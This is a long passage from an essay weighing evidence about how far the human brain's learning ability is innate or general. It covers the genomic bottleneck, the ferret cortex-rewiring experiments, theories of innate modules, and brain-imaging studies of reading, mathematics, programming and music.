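In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compares the genome's capacity with the information needed to specify the brain's wiring. He assumes about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections in all. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so listing every connection would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or about 460 terabytes. That is some 600,000 times the genome's capacity.

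In principle, a genome could specify every connection in a brain if the brain is small enough. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table showing which of them connect to which takes about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits. In worms from the same inbred strain, the wiring is largely identical.

The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections, a mismatch Zador calls the *genomic bottleneck*. Instead, the genome has to contain rules for growing them. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size.

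This supports step 5 only weakly. The specification of the brain is short compared with the finished brain, but 775 megabytes can hold a lot of design. The compressed source code of Linux, a large and complicated operating system, would fit into that space several times. However, 775 megabytes is the maximum that could be available for the brain's design, since the genome also has to specify the rest of the body and much human DNA has no known function. The marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human, so the quantity of DNA is a poor guide to how much design it contains.

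### How a short genome can hold strong assumptions

A learner's inductive bias can take very little information to specify, even when it affects billions of connections. If a network takes images of 28 by 28 pixels and connects every pixel to each of 784 neurons in the next layer, the designer has to set or train 614,656 connection strengths. A *convolutional* network instead applies one small pattern detector at every position in the image, and a detector three pixels square needs only nine numbers. This design assumes that an edge or a corner looks the same wherever it appears, which is true of the visual world and lets the network learn from fewer examples.

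Much more specific knowledge can also fit through the bottleneck. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, trained a network with about 600,000 connection strengths to read handwritten digits. A second network, with about 2,000 parameters, represented the genome. Every neuron in the large network had a label of 0s and 1s, and the small network calculated each connection's strength from the labels of the two neurons it joined.

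The researchers trained the large network briefly, fitted the small one to the result, rebuilt the large one from the small one's output, and repeated the cycle. A large network built this way read 94 percent of new digits correctly before any training of its own. A network with random connections gets 10 percent right, and full training brings it to about 98 percent. Even when the small network, the "genome", was about 1,000 times smaller than the large one, the newly built large network scored 79 percent.

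This built-in knowledge was narrow. When Shuvaev and colleagues switched the task from digits to pictures of clothing, the prepared network learned somewhat more slowly than one that started at random. They then prepared a deeper network on colour photographs of animals and vehicles and gave it the task of reading house numbers. Rules for its first two layers gave it a head start, but rules for its last two layers, which are closest to the final answer, made it worse than a random start. So the same compression method can store both widely useful and highly specialised structure.

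If each of the 2,000 parameters takes four bytes, the digit reader's "genome" occupies 8 kilobytes. One percent of the human genome's capacity would hold nearly a thousand "genomes" of that size. Cells don't store designs in this format, and the experiment compressed its network by a factor of a few hundred, far less than the brain would need. Still, the calculation suggests that lack of space does not rule out a brain with hundreds of specialised parts.

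The bottleneck is therefore weak evidence in the dispute over how much is innate, and people have used it on both sides. Jacob Cannell's essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* argues that most mental machinery must be learned because the genome's capacity is limited. In his view, copying extra DNA takes energy, and evolution finds short designs more easily than long ones. He admits that these effects are hard to quantify, and the lungfish's very large genome suggests that at least some animals can bear the burden of extra DNA.

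Zador accepts the same limit and concludes that most animal behaviour is innate. Colts can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Some closely related species of deer mice dig different kinds of burrow, and pups fostered by another species dig like their biological parents. Zador explains this by comparing two species that end up equally capable. If one has 98 percent of its adult ability at birth and the other has 50 percent and needs a month to learn the rest, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and they can breed sooner. Learning is worth the delay when it leads to greater ability in the end, for instance because conditions change within a lifetime.

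Zador's examples are better evidence about spiders and mice than about people. He calls humans an outlier because they probably spend more time learning than any other animal. His account of how innate and learned structure work together applies more directly to people. Rats, for example, have neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular place, and together these neurons form a map. Young rats form such a map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps seems to be innate, but each map depends on the place they explore.

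### One procedure for the whole cortex

The *neocortex* is the folded outer sheet of the brain that handles perception, planning and language. In 1978, the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle pointed out that it looks much the same everywhere, with similar layers of cells, and columns of neurons running through them, in the areas for sight, hearing, touch and movement. He proposed that all these areas carry out the same basic operation, and that an area becomes visual or auditory because of where its signals come from and where it sends its output.

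If Mountcastle was right, an area that normally handles sound should be able to handle sight when it receives signals from the eyes. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues tested this in ferrets, which are born with very immature brains. They operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the auditory thalamus, which normally relays signals from the ears to the auditory cortex.

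The auditory cortex normally contains a one-dimensional map of sound frequencies, from low to high. *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* (Roe, Pallas and colleagues) reports that in the rewired ferrets it contained a two-dimensional map of the retina. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur) reports that it also contained groups of neurons that responded to edges at a particular angle, as neurons in the visual cortex do. These groups were arranged in a less orderly way than in a normal visual cortex.

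These findings did not show what the animals experienced or could do, but *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway* (von Melchner, Pallas and Sur, 2000) reported a behavioural test. The researchers rewired only one hemisphere of each ferret's brain, leaving the other as a comparison. They trained the ferrets to go to one side when a light reached the normal hemisphere and to the other side when they heard a sound (Mind Hacks, *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard*, 2006). When the researchers then showed a light to the rewired hemisphere, the ferrets went to the side for light. They should have gone to the sound side if the signal had seemed like a sound.

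Some visual signals might still have been reaching the rewired hemisphere by the normal route, so the researchers destroyed the visual relay station on that side. The ferrets continued to respond to the light as something visual, but they stopped doing so when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex as well. The ferrets could also distinguish coarse stripes from fine ones through the rewired pathway, although the normal pathway could detect finer stripes.

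The experiment is strong evidence that the auditory cortex's assignment to sound isn't fixed. It is more controversial as evidence for a common learning procedure. *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), a critical review, argues that detecting a light requires only generic signal detection, so the behaviour doesn't prove that the area took on a new function. The result with stripes goes somewhat beyond detection, but it doesn't show that the ferrets used the neurons tuned to angles.

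Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999), in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*, found that rewiring changed the auditory cortex's connections to the opposite hemisphere but not those it received from the thalamus. The weaker eyesight could therefore come from original circuitry that suits sound better than sight, or equally from the crude surgery, as Cannell suggests. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

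The ferrets' auditory cortex also had an easier task than the child's visual cortex in LeCun's thought experiment about a shuffled optic nerve. The ferrets' signals kept enough of the retina's order for neighbouring neurons to respond to neighbouring points of the image. A procedure that can learn from orderly signals from eyes and ears may work very generally across the senses and still be unable to learn arbitrary patterns.

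Research on development indicates that both genes and experience help form cortical areas. According to *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry*, the cortex begins as a layered sheet with common features throughout. Chemical gradients and proteins that switch genes on and off then divide it into regions. Neural activity partly shapes some finer structures, such as the clusters of cells in rodents that each serve one whisker.

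Cannell's "universal learning machine" is the boldest interpretation of this evidence. He proposes that all significant mental algorithms are learned, but that some things are innate, including the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits. The visual cortex can contain 200 million neurons without needing more genetic information than a small area, because development can repeat the same pattern. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes bases a forecast of a fast takeoff on a related view of the brain.

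Cannell acknowledges some evidence for innate modules. Anatomists have found the same cortical areas doing the same jobs in the same places across brains. A uniform learner could produce this regularity if the nerves from the eyes and ears always arrived at the same spots, but innate modules could produce it too. He also says that people's inability to learn something would not be enough to refute his hypothesis, because they might lack time or resources. That is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test.

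### The case for many built-in parts

The philosopher of psychology Peter Carruthers defends a more detailed innate design in *Innateness in Mind*. He uses "innate" to mean simply "unlearned". Everybody believes in innateness in this sense, since a creature with no way of learning could never acquire one by learning. The disagreement is over whether people have a few general learning mechanisms or many that each contain unlearned information about one subject.

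He gives the desert ant as an example of a specialised learner. An ant wanders over featureless sand until it finds food, then heads straight back to its nest. On the way out it tracks its direction by the sun and its distance by roughly how many steps it has taken, and it combines the two into a running estimate of where the nest is. The ant learns something new on every trip, but the method is useful only for navigation. So an animal's ability to learn doesn't show that it uses a general mechanism.

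Algebra meets none of the three conditions that Carruthers looks for as evidence that a human ability is innate: it would have helped our ancestors, people develop it in very different environments, and it appears early in infancy despite little opportunity to learn it. He grants that these can occur separately, so he relies on them in combination.

He also warns against treating "innate" as meaning "unchangeable". People are born with a dislike of bitter tastes, yet many come to enjoy them.

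The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has assembled much of the evidence from infants. In *Core knowledge* (2007), she and Katherine Kinzler proposed that human thought builds on at least four innate systems, for objects, actions, number and space. Infants look longer at events that seem to surprise them, such as a solid object appearing to pass through another. At six months they can tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12. Adults' accuracy also depends on the ratio between the numbers when they have to judge without counting, which suggests that people keep a single number system for life.

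A six-month-old has already had plenty of experience, though, so some of this knowledge might be learned quickly. Experiments with animals can control for experience, and Zador mentions monkeys that grew up without seeing a face and preferred faces the first time they saw any. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds that humans respond to face-like shapes while still in the womb. Both findings support an innate interest in faces. But a very simple circuit that directs attention to two dark spots above a third could produce that preference, and general learning could supply the rest of what we know about faces.

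Evidence for built-in parts doesn't yet explain algebra. Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist, tried to fill this gap in *The cognitive niche* (2010), a direct answer to Wallace. He argued that early humans survived by reasoning about cause and effect. They made traps, drove game together, removed poisons from plants and used language to share what they knew. This reasoning relied on intuitive theories about objects, forces, places, substances and other people's minds. All of it was useful to people without writing, so Wallace's surplus was smaller than he thought.

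Pinker's second proposal covers what remained. He suggested that people can apply these intuitive theories to abstract subjects by metaphor and combine them in new ways. They speak of prices rising and of numbers lying between other numbers, as if both were objects in space. (Neuroscientists have a related hypothesis about brain circuits, neuronal recycling, in which a cultural skill takes over circuits that evolved for a similar older function.)

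Pinker's account answers Wallace without invoking a spiritual influence, but it relies heavily on metaphor and combination. If people can connect any intuitive theory to any subject, that ability is itself rather general, and a defender of the versatility argument could say that it is the mechanism in question. Pinker explains where the raw materials of mathematics come from better than he explains how people assemble them.

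In 2002, Cosmides and Tooby distinguished dedicated intelligence, such as an ant's, which solves one kind of problem, from improvisational intelligence, which finds new solutions to unfamiliar problems. They proposed that evolution built improvisational intelligence by combining many dedicated systems. In their view, a fully general reasoner would have too many possibilities to consider, while specialised systems quickly draw useful conclusions about objects, plants, tools or people. Combining many of these systems widens the range of problems they can handle together.

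A mind made of specialised mechanisms also needs a way to use information that is true only in certain circumstances. A path may be safe only in summer, and a story about a talking wolf should not change what a child believes about real wolves. Cosmides and Tooby suggested that the mind attaches something like labels to its beliefs, recording where each came from and when it applies. These labels would let people reason about plans, fictions and other people's opinions without confusing them with facts. Because the labels would work for any subject, even this strongly modular theory includes a mechanism that looks general.

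Their best-known experimental evidence comes from the Wason selection task, in which people decide which of four cards they must turn over to check an "if, then" rule. Usually a quarter of people or fewer choose correctly when the rule is about letters and numbers. Success rates of two thirds or more are common when the rule is about who is entitled to a benefit, such as who may drink beer, although the logic is the same. Cosmides attributed the difference to an innate system for detecting cheats. Dan Sperber and colleagues showed in 1995 that rules that don't involve cheating can produce similar success if the wording makes the relevant cases easy to see. The experiments show that a problem's content affects reasoning, but they don't establish that a special system for social exchange is the cause.

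### Which reading survives

No part of the brain seems to have evolved because it helped with algebra, the violin or programming. This evidence fits step 3 well if "no specialised design" has only that modest meaning. Programming has existed for three generations, which is too few for the brain to have evolved for it. For writing and written arithmetic, the number of generations is weaker evidence than the fact that children can learn both even if their ancestors did neither.

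The brain has some specialised parts. The eyes and ears feed separate systems with their own built-in structure, and even Cannell's theory includes innate circuits and a separate reward system. It is still unclear how far specialisation extends beyond perception, movement and motivation. The work on ferrets and infants doesn't resolve this question, so step 4 remains unproven.

The remaining reading is that a short specification is enough to build the learner. This is true if "short" means less than a gigabyte, but a forecast of sudden progress requires something much shorter, such as a handful of ideas that a research team could discover. The genome could have specified either one learning rule that development repeats across the cortex or hundreds of separate designs that evolution accumulated over hundreds of millions of years.

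## How brains take on mathematics, programming and music

Brain scans can show which circuits people use for a skill that is too recent to have circuits of its own. If such skills used different brain areas in different people, or all depended on one all-purpose system, this would support step 4 of the versatility argument, which claims that the learning mechanism is general. If each skill used circuits that already did something similar, the learner's specialised parts would matter more. Of these skills, neuroscientists have studied reading most closely. It isn't one of the argument's usual examples, but it raises the same puzzle.

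### Reading

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and the neurologist Laurent Cohen set out the hypothesis of *neuronal recycling* in *Cultural Recycling of Cortical Maps* (2007). They claim that evolution gives infants organised brain circuits, which influence everything they learn later. In their account, people can learn a new cultural skill only if the brain has a "neuronal niche" for it, a set of circuits that already does something close to what the skill requires and that experience can still redirect in good part. Learning the skill converts some of the niche to the new use. Because the old organisation never disappears completely, it affects how easily people learn the skill and what forms the skill can take.

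For reading, the niche is a patch of cortex on the underside of the left hemisphere, in the part of the visual system that recognises objects. Neuroscientists call it the visual word form area. Dehaene noted in *Inside the Letterbox* (2013) that readers of Japanese, Hebrew, English and Italian use very similar brain networks, including this patch.

*Built to Adapt* (Hauptman, Liu and Bedny, 2024), a review of how brains adapt to unusual experiences and new skills, discusses two explanations for the location. One is that this part of the visual system has strong connections to the language network even before a child can read. The other is that its neurons are already suited to letter-like shapes, such as the junctions where lines meet, and that people have gradually changed their scripts to suit these neurons, much as they build violins to fit human arms.

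Digits provide evidence for the first explanation. The brain has separate areas for digits and letters, and shape can't explain the separation because the symbols are so similar. A zero looks like the letter O, and V can be a letter or the Roman numeral for five. *A number-form area in the blind* reports that the digit area is in the same place in blind people as in sighted people, and proposes that its connections to older circuits for quantity determine its location.

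Monkeys provide evidence for the second. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* describes recordings from the object-recognition area of monkeys that had never been trained on letters. A simple calculation on the neurons' signals was enough to tell words from other strings of letters, so the monkeys' visual systems already produced much of the information that a reader needs.

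*How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues, 2010) reports brain scans of 63 adults from Brazil and Portugal. Ten could not read, 22 had not gone to school as children but had learned to read as adults, and 31 had gone to school in childhood. Most earlier studies had compared only schooled with unschooled people, so they could not separate the effects of reading from the other effects of school.

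The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. Participants looked at sentences, strings of letters, faces, houses, tools and checkerboards, and listened to speech. The word area responded more strongly to letters in people who read better, and reading performance accounted for almost half of the differences between people in this response. Most of the increase was between people who could not read and those who had learned as adults, and further fluency added little.

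Literacy changed other responses too. Written sentences activated nearly all of the left hemisphere's network for spoken language. The primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, responded more strongly to horizontal checkerboards, which occupy the same part of the visual field as a line of print, but not to vertical ones. The response to spoken sentences roughly doubled in a region that analyses speech sounds.

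Dehaene and colleagues also looked for what reading had displaced. In people who could not read, the area that responds to words in readers responded to faces, tools and checkerboards. In readers, its responses to checkerboards and faces were somewhat weaker. The spots that responded most strongly to faces were equally active in both groups. Responses to faces were weaker only in the surrounding cortex, possibly because words had kept the face area from spreading. This difference was clearest in people who had learned to read as children. The team described the competition between words and other images as modest.

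Later studies suggest that the competition between reading and face recognition is even weaker. *Does Neuronal Recycling Result in Destructive Competition?* reports a study of 97 people from the same socioeconomic background who read well, poorly or not at all. Those who could read were better at recognising faces and objects, even after adjusting for cognitive ability and familiarity with tests. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* (2024) describes a randomised trial in which five-year-olds learned either reading or spoken-language skills. The lessons changed how the children's visual cortex responded to text, faces and objects, but a stronger response to words was not associated with a weaker response to anything else.

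As children learn to read, responses to words may displace responses to limbs or tools rather than faces. Stanford University's *Stanford study shows children recycle brain regions when acquiring new skills* describes a project that followed about 30 children aged 5 to 12. According to *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition*, studies of this kind found that responses to words developed in areas that had earlier responded more strongly to pictures of limbs or tools.

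Learning to read does make people measurably worse at matching mirror images. The visual system tends to treat mirror images as the same object, since a cup is the same cup whether its handle points left or right. This tendency makes it harder to learn to tell b from d. *A cultural side effect* reports an experiment in which adults had to say whether two pictures showed the same thing, regardless of which way it faced. Mirror images of familiar objects slowed readers down or led them to make mistakes, but had almost no effect on people who could not read. Readers had partly unlearned the tendency to treat mirror images as the same.

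These results are consistent with a brain that is already organised in ways a new skill has to work around, but they don't show that evolution built all of that organisation. A six-year-old has spent years looking at objects before learning the alphabet, so the habit of ignoring the difference between left and right could be learned. The word area's consistent location isn't proof either, because fixed connections could produce it even in a uniform cortex.

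The recycling hypothesis is also hard to test when stated broadly. *The Neural Bases of Graphical Perception* reports that a referee asked for examples of cultural inventions that do not depend on recycling. It answers that there can be none, since every invention goes beyond our evolutionary heritage and has to use brain areas that first did something else. This broad version is true almost by definition, and even a believer in one uniform learning algorithm could accept it. The narrower version could be proved false, because it predicts that the areas used for a given skill will vary only slightly between people and cultures.

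The narrower form does not easily explain the brains of people born blind. Parts of their visual cortex respond to language, mathematics and tasks that require mental control, none of which resembles seeing. Hauptman and colleagues conclude from such cases that human cortex is more flexible than Dehaene and Cohen's original account suggests. They still think evolution prepared some systems for particular work, including language. They also suspect that this flexibility is greatest early in life, so these cases may be weak evidence about how an adult learns to program.

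### Mathematics

A plausible precursor of mathematics is the *approximate number sense*, the rough sense of quantity that Spelke and Kinzler count among the innate systems. It appears well before six months of age. In 2009, Véronique Izard and colleagues played sequences of sounds to newborns, about two days old on average, and showed them pictures of several objects. The babies looked longer when the number of objects matched the number of sounds. Many other animals also estimate quantities. Macaques have neurons that each respond most strongly to a particular number of dots or tones, and more weakly to numbers further from it.

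In a common model of this ability, the brain represents each number as a blurred value, and the blur grows in proportion to the number. The chance of correctly saying which of two groups, n₁ and n₂, is larger is then

P(correct) = Φ( |n₁ − n₂| / (w × √(n₁² + n₂²)) )

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the value in brackets, and w measures how imprecise a person's estimates are. With w at 0.15, roughly typical of adults, a person tells 5 dots from 10 correctly 99.9 percent of the time. The same is true of 50 and 100, because only the ratio matters. Accuracy falls to 69 percent for 90 and 100, and to 52 percent, barely better than chance, for 99 and 100.

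Traces of this system survive in educated adults. In Scientific American's *The Brain and the Written Word*, Dehaene mentions people who give up $1,000 when selling an apartment but bargain hard to buy a carpet for $40 instead of $50. However, a sense of number too coarse to distinguish 99 from 100 is no basis for algebra, where an equation is false if its two sides differ even slightly.

Marie Amalric and Dehaene looked for a connection between this old ability and advanced mathematics in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians* (2016). They scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 academics of equal standing from other fields while the participants judged whether spoken statements were true, false or meaningless. Some statements were about algebra, analysis, geometry or topology, and others were about general knowledge.

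In the mathematicians, all four kinds of mathematics activated the same network on both sides of the brain, spanning parts of the frontal, parietal and lower temporal lobes. The other academics, who mostly could not follow the mathematical statements, did not show this pattern. The network largely avoided the language areas. It overlapped with regions that both groups used for simple sums and for recognising written numbers, and nearby regions responded slightly less to faces in the mathematicians. Amalric and Dehaene concluded that advanced mathematics and the basic sense of number share a circuit that does not depend on language. In a later study with a colleague, they found the same network in three blind mathematicians, so it can develop without years of looking at diagrams and formulas.

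Brain damage can also impair language while sparing some mathematical ability. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues examined three men whose injuries had destroyed most of their grammar. The men could no longer tell from word order who had done what to whom, but they could still tell that 59 − 13 differs from 13 − 59 and solve problems with brackets.

The connection with the number sense is less certain. The network in the mathematicians' brains lies close to regions that become active in almost any demanding task, so it might be a general reasoning system that the mathematicians were using intensively. Amalric and Dehaene replied that difficult statements about general knowledge did not activate it. Their reply is only partly convincing, because a hard question about topology may require several steps of reasoning, while one about history mainly tests whether someone remembers a fact.

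Hauptman and colleagues cite more direct evidence. A program trained to tell from a brain scan how many dots a person is looking at fails when it is given scans of people looking at digits. The brain therefore seems to represent approximate quantities and exact numbers in neighbouring but different ways. Children can also estimate quantities from birth but need years to learn what number words mean. Hauptman and colleagues think that the old number sense contributes to mathematics but that general reasoning and language must supply much of the rest.

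The cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez made the more basic objection in *Is There Really an Evolved Capacity for Number?* (2017). He argued that telling larger quantities from smaller ones is different from using numbers, which are exact and symbolic and can be used to calculate. He proposed the word "quantical" for the abilities of infants and animals, and kept "numerical" for what people learn from their culture. He compared arithmetic to snowboarding, which requires an evolved sense of balance but is not itself something humans evolved a capacity for. He also took the scarcity of words for exact numbers in many languages as evidence against an evolved capacity for number.

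The neuroscientist Andreas Nieder, who has recorded from number neurons in monkeys, replied in the same year that the human faculty for number is still rooted in this biological heritage. He and Núñez largely agree about what animals can do, and their disagreement is partly about the word "number". *The Enculturated Move From Proto-Arithmetic to Arithmetic* similarly distinguishes the older abilities, which it calls "proto-arithmetic", from arithmetic itself. It argues that explaining how people get from one to the other requires cultural factors, including some beyond language.

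Núñez's distinction helps the versatility argument at first, because it means that evolution supplied less of mathematics than the term "number sense" suggests. But it helps the cultural-content reply just as much, because learners get the rest from other people. It counts against the idea that arithmetic is the evolved sense of quantity with symbols attached.

Even in mathematics far from arithmetic, older abilities seem to affect which ideas people find natural. Dehaene's example is complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. Mathematicians long used them while doubting that they made sense, and became comfortable with them once someone described them as points on a plane. The algebra stayed the same, but people could now use their sense of space to think about it.

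### Programming

Programming languages contain English words, and programmers build long expressions by nesting shorter ones, much as speakers do with phrases. Understanding code might therefore use the brain's language network. In 2020, two teams tested this with different comparisons.

*Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* reports two experiments in which Anna Ivanova's team gave people problems written in code and problems that described the same content in ordinary sentences. One experiment used Python, and the other used ScratchJr, a children's language whose instructions are pictures. The brain's language network responded strongly to the sentences, but weakly or not at all to the code. The code strongly activated the *multiple-demand network* on both sides of the brain, a set of frontal and parietal regions that people use for logic,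 mathematics, problem solving and many other difficult tasks.

In *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* (2020), Liu, Kim and colleagues scanned the brains of expert programmers with an average of 11 years' experience. Reading code activated frontal and parietal regions, mainly on the left side. From the pattern of activity there, the researchers could tell whether a programmer was reading a "for" loop, which repeats an instruction, or an "if" conditional, which carries out an instruction only when a condition is true. The same people did logic problems, algebra, language tasks and a task that required ignoring distracting information. The brain activity for code overlapped most with that for logic, somewhat less with that for algebra, and only slightly with that for language and the distraction task.

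The two teams agree that understanding code does not depend mainly on the language network, but they differ on how general the system behind it is. Ivanova's team identified it as the network used for nearly all hard tasks, whereas Liu and colleagues found little overlap with one such task and a lot with formal logic. Their choice of comparison tasks may explain some of the difference. A system for following abstract rules would still be very general, but less so than one used for all difficult tasks.

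The multiple-demand network is the best physical candidate for the general mechanism in step 4. It takes part in tasks with nothing obvious in common, including newly invented ones. In a 2018 study of patients with brain injuries, Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues found that patients who had lost more of this network were worse at solving unfamiliar problems, as one would expect if it is the general mechanism. Damage to the language network did not have this effect.

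Still, the network isn't enough to support the versatility argument. The scans of programmers mostly measure holding a rule in mind and applying it, which is different from learning or discovering the rule. The network also depends on other systems to recognise the symbols on the screen and recall their meanings. Monkeys have a version of the network too. Hauptman and colleagues describe neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex that follow rules such as "if cue A, then respond to a matching stimulus". So the network's existence alone can't explain why people write software and monkeys don't, though its greater size in humans might help explain it.

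Liu and Marina Bedny then scanned 22 college students before and after their first programming course, a one-semester introduction to Python (*Learning to program "recycles" preexisting frontoparietal population codes of logical algorithms*, 2025). After the course, reading Python activated the frontal and parietal reasoning network. Before the course, when the students could not read Python, the same network already responded to plain-English descriptions of the programs, and its activity distinguished loops from conditionals. The activity patterns before and after the course shared information.

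The course seems to have taught the students a notation for ideas that their brains could already represent. The results count against the alternative, that their brains built representations of loops and conditionals from scratch during the course, as artificial neural networks do in training. In OneNeuro Initiative's *Researchers watched students' brains as they learned to program* (2025), Bedny says that a programming class "'recycles' your logic brain areas for code".

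She also says that people have this foundation "by the time you get to college", so it could come from evolution or from practice. A first-year student has had about eighteen years of instructions such as "stir until it thickens" and "if it rains, take the bus", as well as years of school mathematics. Eight-month-old infants already use frontal and parietal regions when they learn simple rules, and there is some evidence that babies can work out by elimination where a hidden object must be. Hauptman and colleagues nevertheless leave open how much of the reasoning that programmers reuse is built in.

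Language also plays a larger role in programming than the scans of experts suggest. In 2020, Chantel Prat and colleagues taught Python to adults who had never programmed. Reasoning ability and working memory together explained 34 percent of the differences in how well they learned. Aptitude for foreign languages explained 17 percent, and skill with numbers only 2 percent. These results are compatible with the scans if people need language mainly to learn from lessons and other people, and need it less once they can read code. Wakamiya's difficulties with English while learning Swift fit this explanation. It is also close to what we would expect if the cultural-content reply is right.

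### Music

People may have evolved to make music. If they did, playing the violin is a weaker example for the versatility argument than programming in Python, because it would extend an ability that natural selection had favoured directly.

Pinker took the opposite view in *How the Mind Works* (1997), calling music "auditory cheesecake". People enjoy cheesecake because it contains concentrated doses of the fat and sugar that their ancestors needed. He argued that music similarly stimulates abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as understanding speech, separating sounds in a noisy place, recognising emotional cries and controlling movement.

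Two papers published together in 2021 argue that music is an adaptation, but they disagree about what it was for. In *Origins of music in credible signaling*, Samuel Mehr and colleagues propose that music evolved as a signal that is hard to fake. A parent who sings to a baby shows the baby that it has the parent's attention. A group that sings and dances in time shows outsiders that its members have practised together and can cooperate. In *Music as a coevolved system for social bonding*, Patrick Savage and colleagues argue that music's main function was to strengthen ties within groups. They think music may have begun as a cultural invention and then changed which genes natural selection favoured. On that theory, adaptation and cultural content are not sharply distinct.

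Both sides accept that music is universal. A 2019 study by Mehr, Pinker and many others found it in all 315 societies whose records the team checked. This is consistent with music being an adaptation but does not establish that it is one, since every known society also uses fire. Infants provide somewhat better evidence. In 2021, Constance Bainbridge and colleagues played songs in unfamiliar languages to 144 American babies, who relaxed more during lullabies than during other songs. This fits Mehr's theory about parents, but slow, gentle sounds might calm babies even if singing did not evolve for that purpose.

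Pinker answered Mehr and colleagues in a 2021 commentary. He praised their rigour but doubted their theory, because people don't listen to music mainly in the situations it describes and it gives little role to pleasure. His own theory explains why people might enjoy music, but it also has a gap, since it would be compatible with almost any set of musical tastes.

Part of the brain's response to sound looks specialised for music. Dana Boebinger and colleagues (2021), in *Music-selective neural populations arise without musical training*, played a wide range of everyday sounds to ten people with many years of musical training and ten with almost none. They used a statistical method to separate groups of neurons whose responses overlap in a scan. Both sets of listeners had neurons in the auditory cortex that responded strongly to music and only weakly to speech and other sounds. These neurons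 also responded to drumming without a melody and to music from unfamiliar cultures.

People may vary as much as Wallace thought in their ability to perform or compose music, but these results suggest that nearly everyone has the part of the musical faculty used for listening. The results don't show that this part is innate, because the untrained adults had heard music all their lives, and the cortex can develop a specialised area for something that nobody evolved to do, as it does for reading.

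An experiment with an artificial neural network weakens the case that the brain needs an evolved music detector. In *Spontaneous emergence of rudimentary music detectors in deep neural networks* (2024), Gwangsu Kim, Dong-Kyum Kim and Hawoong Jeong trained a network to recognise natural sounds after removing recordings labelled as music from its training data. Some of the network's units still came to respond much more strongly to music than to other sounds. When the researchers cut the music into short pieces and shuffled them, these units responded less, as the human auditory cortex does. When they switched the units off, the network became worse at recognising natural sounds.

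The last result suggests why the units appeared. Many natural sounds, including birdsong and speech, have patterns of pitch and rhythm that extend over time, and music has many of them. A learner that can detect such patterns in general will respond to music even if it has never heard any. This is the sort of by-product that Pinker described. However, this explanation covers only how music is told apart from other sounds. Theories of adaptation are mostly about enjoying music, moving to it and making it, and the network did none of these.

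People with *congenital amusia* have lifelong trouble recognising melodies or noticing wrong notes, although their hearing and intelligence are normal. The condition affects perhaps 1.5 percent of people and runs in families. In 2007, Isabelle Peretz and colleagues found it in 39 percent of the close relatives of people with amusia, compared with 3 percent in other families. A heritable problem that affects music and little else need not be a fault in a part of the brain designed for music. Dyslexia is also heritable and can leave general intelligence intact, even though humans did not evolve to read.

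A fault in general hearing could also explain amusia, and more simply than a fault specific to music. Many people with amusia can't hear small differences in pitch, or can't remember pitches for long. This could affect music more noticeably than speech, because melodies often depend on differences of a semitone or two, while most changes of pitch in English speech are larger. As this explanation predicts, some people with amusia do have slight difficulties with intonation in speech.

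Studies of animals can test whether keeping time to a beat requires a species to have a history of making music. In 2009, Aniruddh Patel and colleagues reported that a cockatoo named Snowball adjusted his movements to the beat when they played a song faster or slower. Patel suspected that moving to a beat is a side effect of the ability to imitate sounds, which parrots and humans share. In 2013, Peter Cook and colleagues trained a sea lion to bob her head to a beat and to keep time with music she had not heard before, although sea lions are not known to be skilled vocal imitators. Neither species makes music with a beat, so keeping time can't be an adaptation for music in cockatoos or sea lions, though it might be in humans, who do it spontaneously and together.

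The brain adapts to playing an instrument partly as it adapts to reading. Thomas Elbert and colleagues reported in 1995 that touching the fingers of the left hand, which press the strings, produced a stronger response in the cortex of nine string players than in people who did not play. The difference was greater in those who had started young. Playing had expanded the use of a region that already served the hand, and nobody doubts that this region has a specialised design.

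### What the three examples can support

Programming is the clearest example of a skill without its own adaptation, because it is so recent. The scans also show that the language network does not treat code as another language, which would have made the skill less surprising. People learn to program with a reasoning system that works on many subjects, and this is the strongest neuroscientific evidence for step 4. However, the scans cannot show how much of that system comes from evolution and how much from eighteen years of practice with rules before people write their first line of code.

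Arithmetic draws on older brain circuits for quantity and space, so it is not wholly new to the brain in the way that step 1 of the versatility argument implies. Topology and abstract algebra are better examples of versatility because they are further from anything that infants or monkeys do, although far fewer people master them.

Music is the weakest of the three examples. If Mehr or Savage is right, learning the violin applies an ability that evolved for making music to a recent instrument. If Pinker is right, evolution didn't select for musical ability any more than it did for programming in Python. The evidence from untrained listeners, artificial networks and amusia is compatible with both views. An argument that depends on skills evolution never selected for can therefore leave out the violin until someone finds better evidence.

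## How cultural content accumulates

Students can learn basic Python in one semester partly because other people did most of the work beforehand. Programmers invented loops and conditionals, tried hundreds of languages and kept the features they liked, and teachers learned which explanations beginners could follow. According to the cultural-content reply, most human skills have a similar history. The reply is stronger if such knowledge can accumulate without much cleverness from any one contributor.

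### Copying, errors and selection

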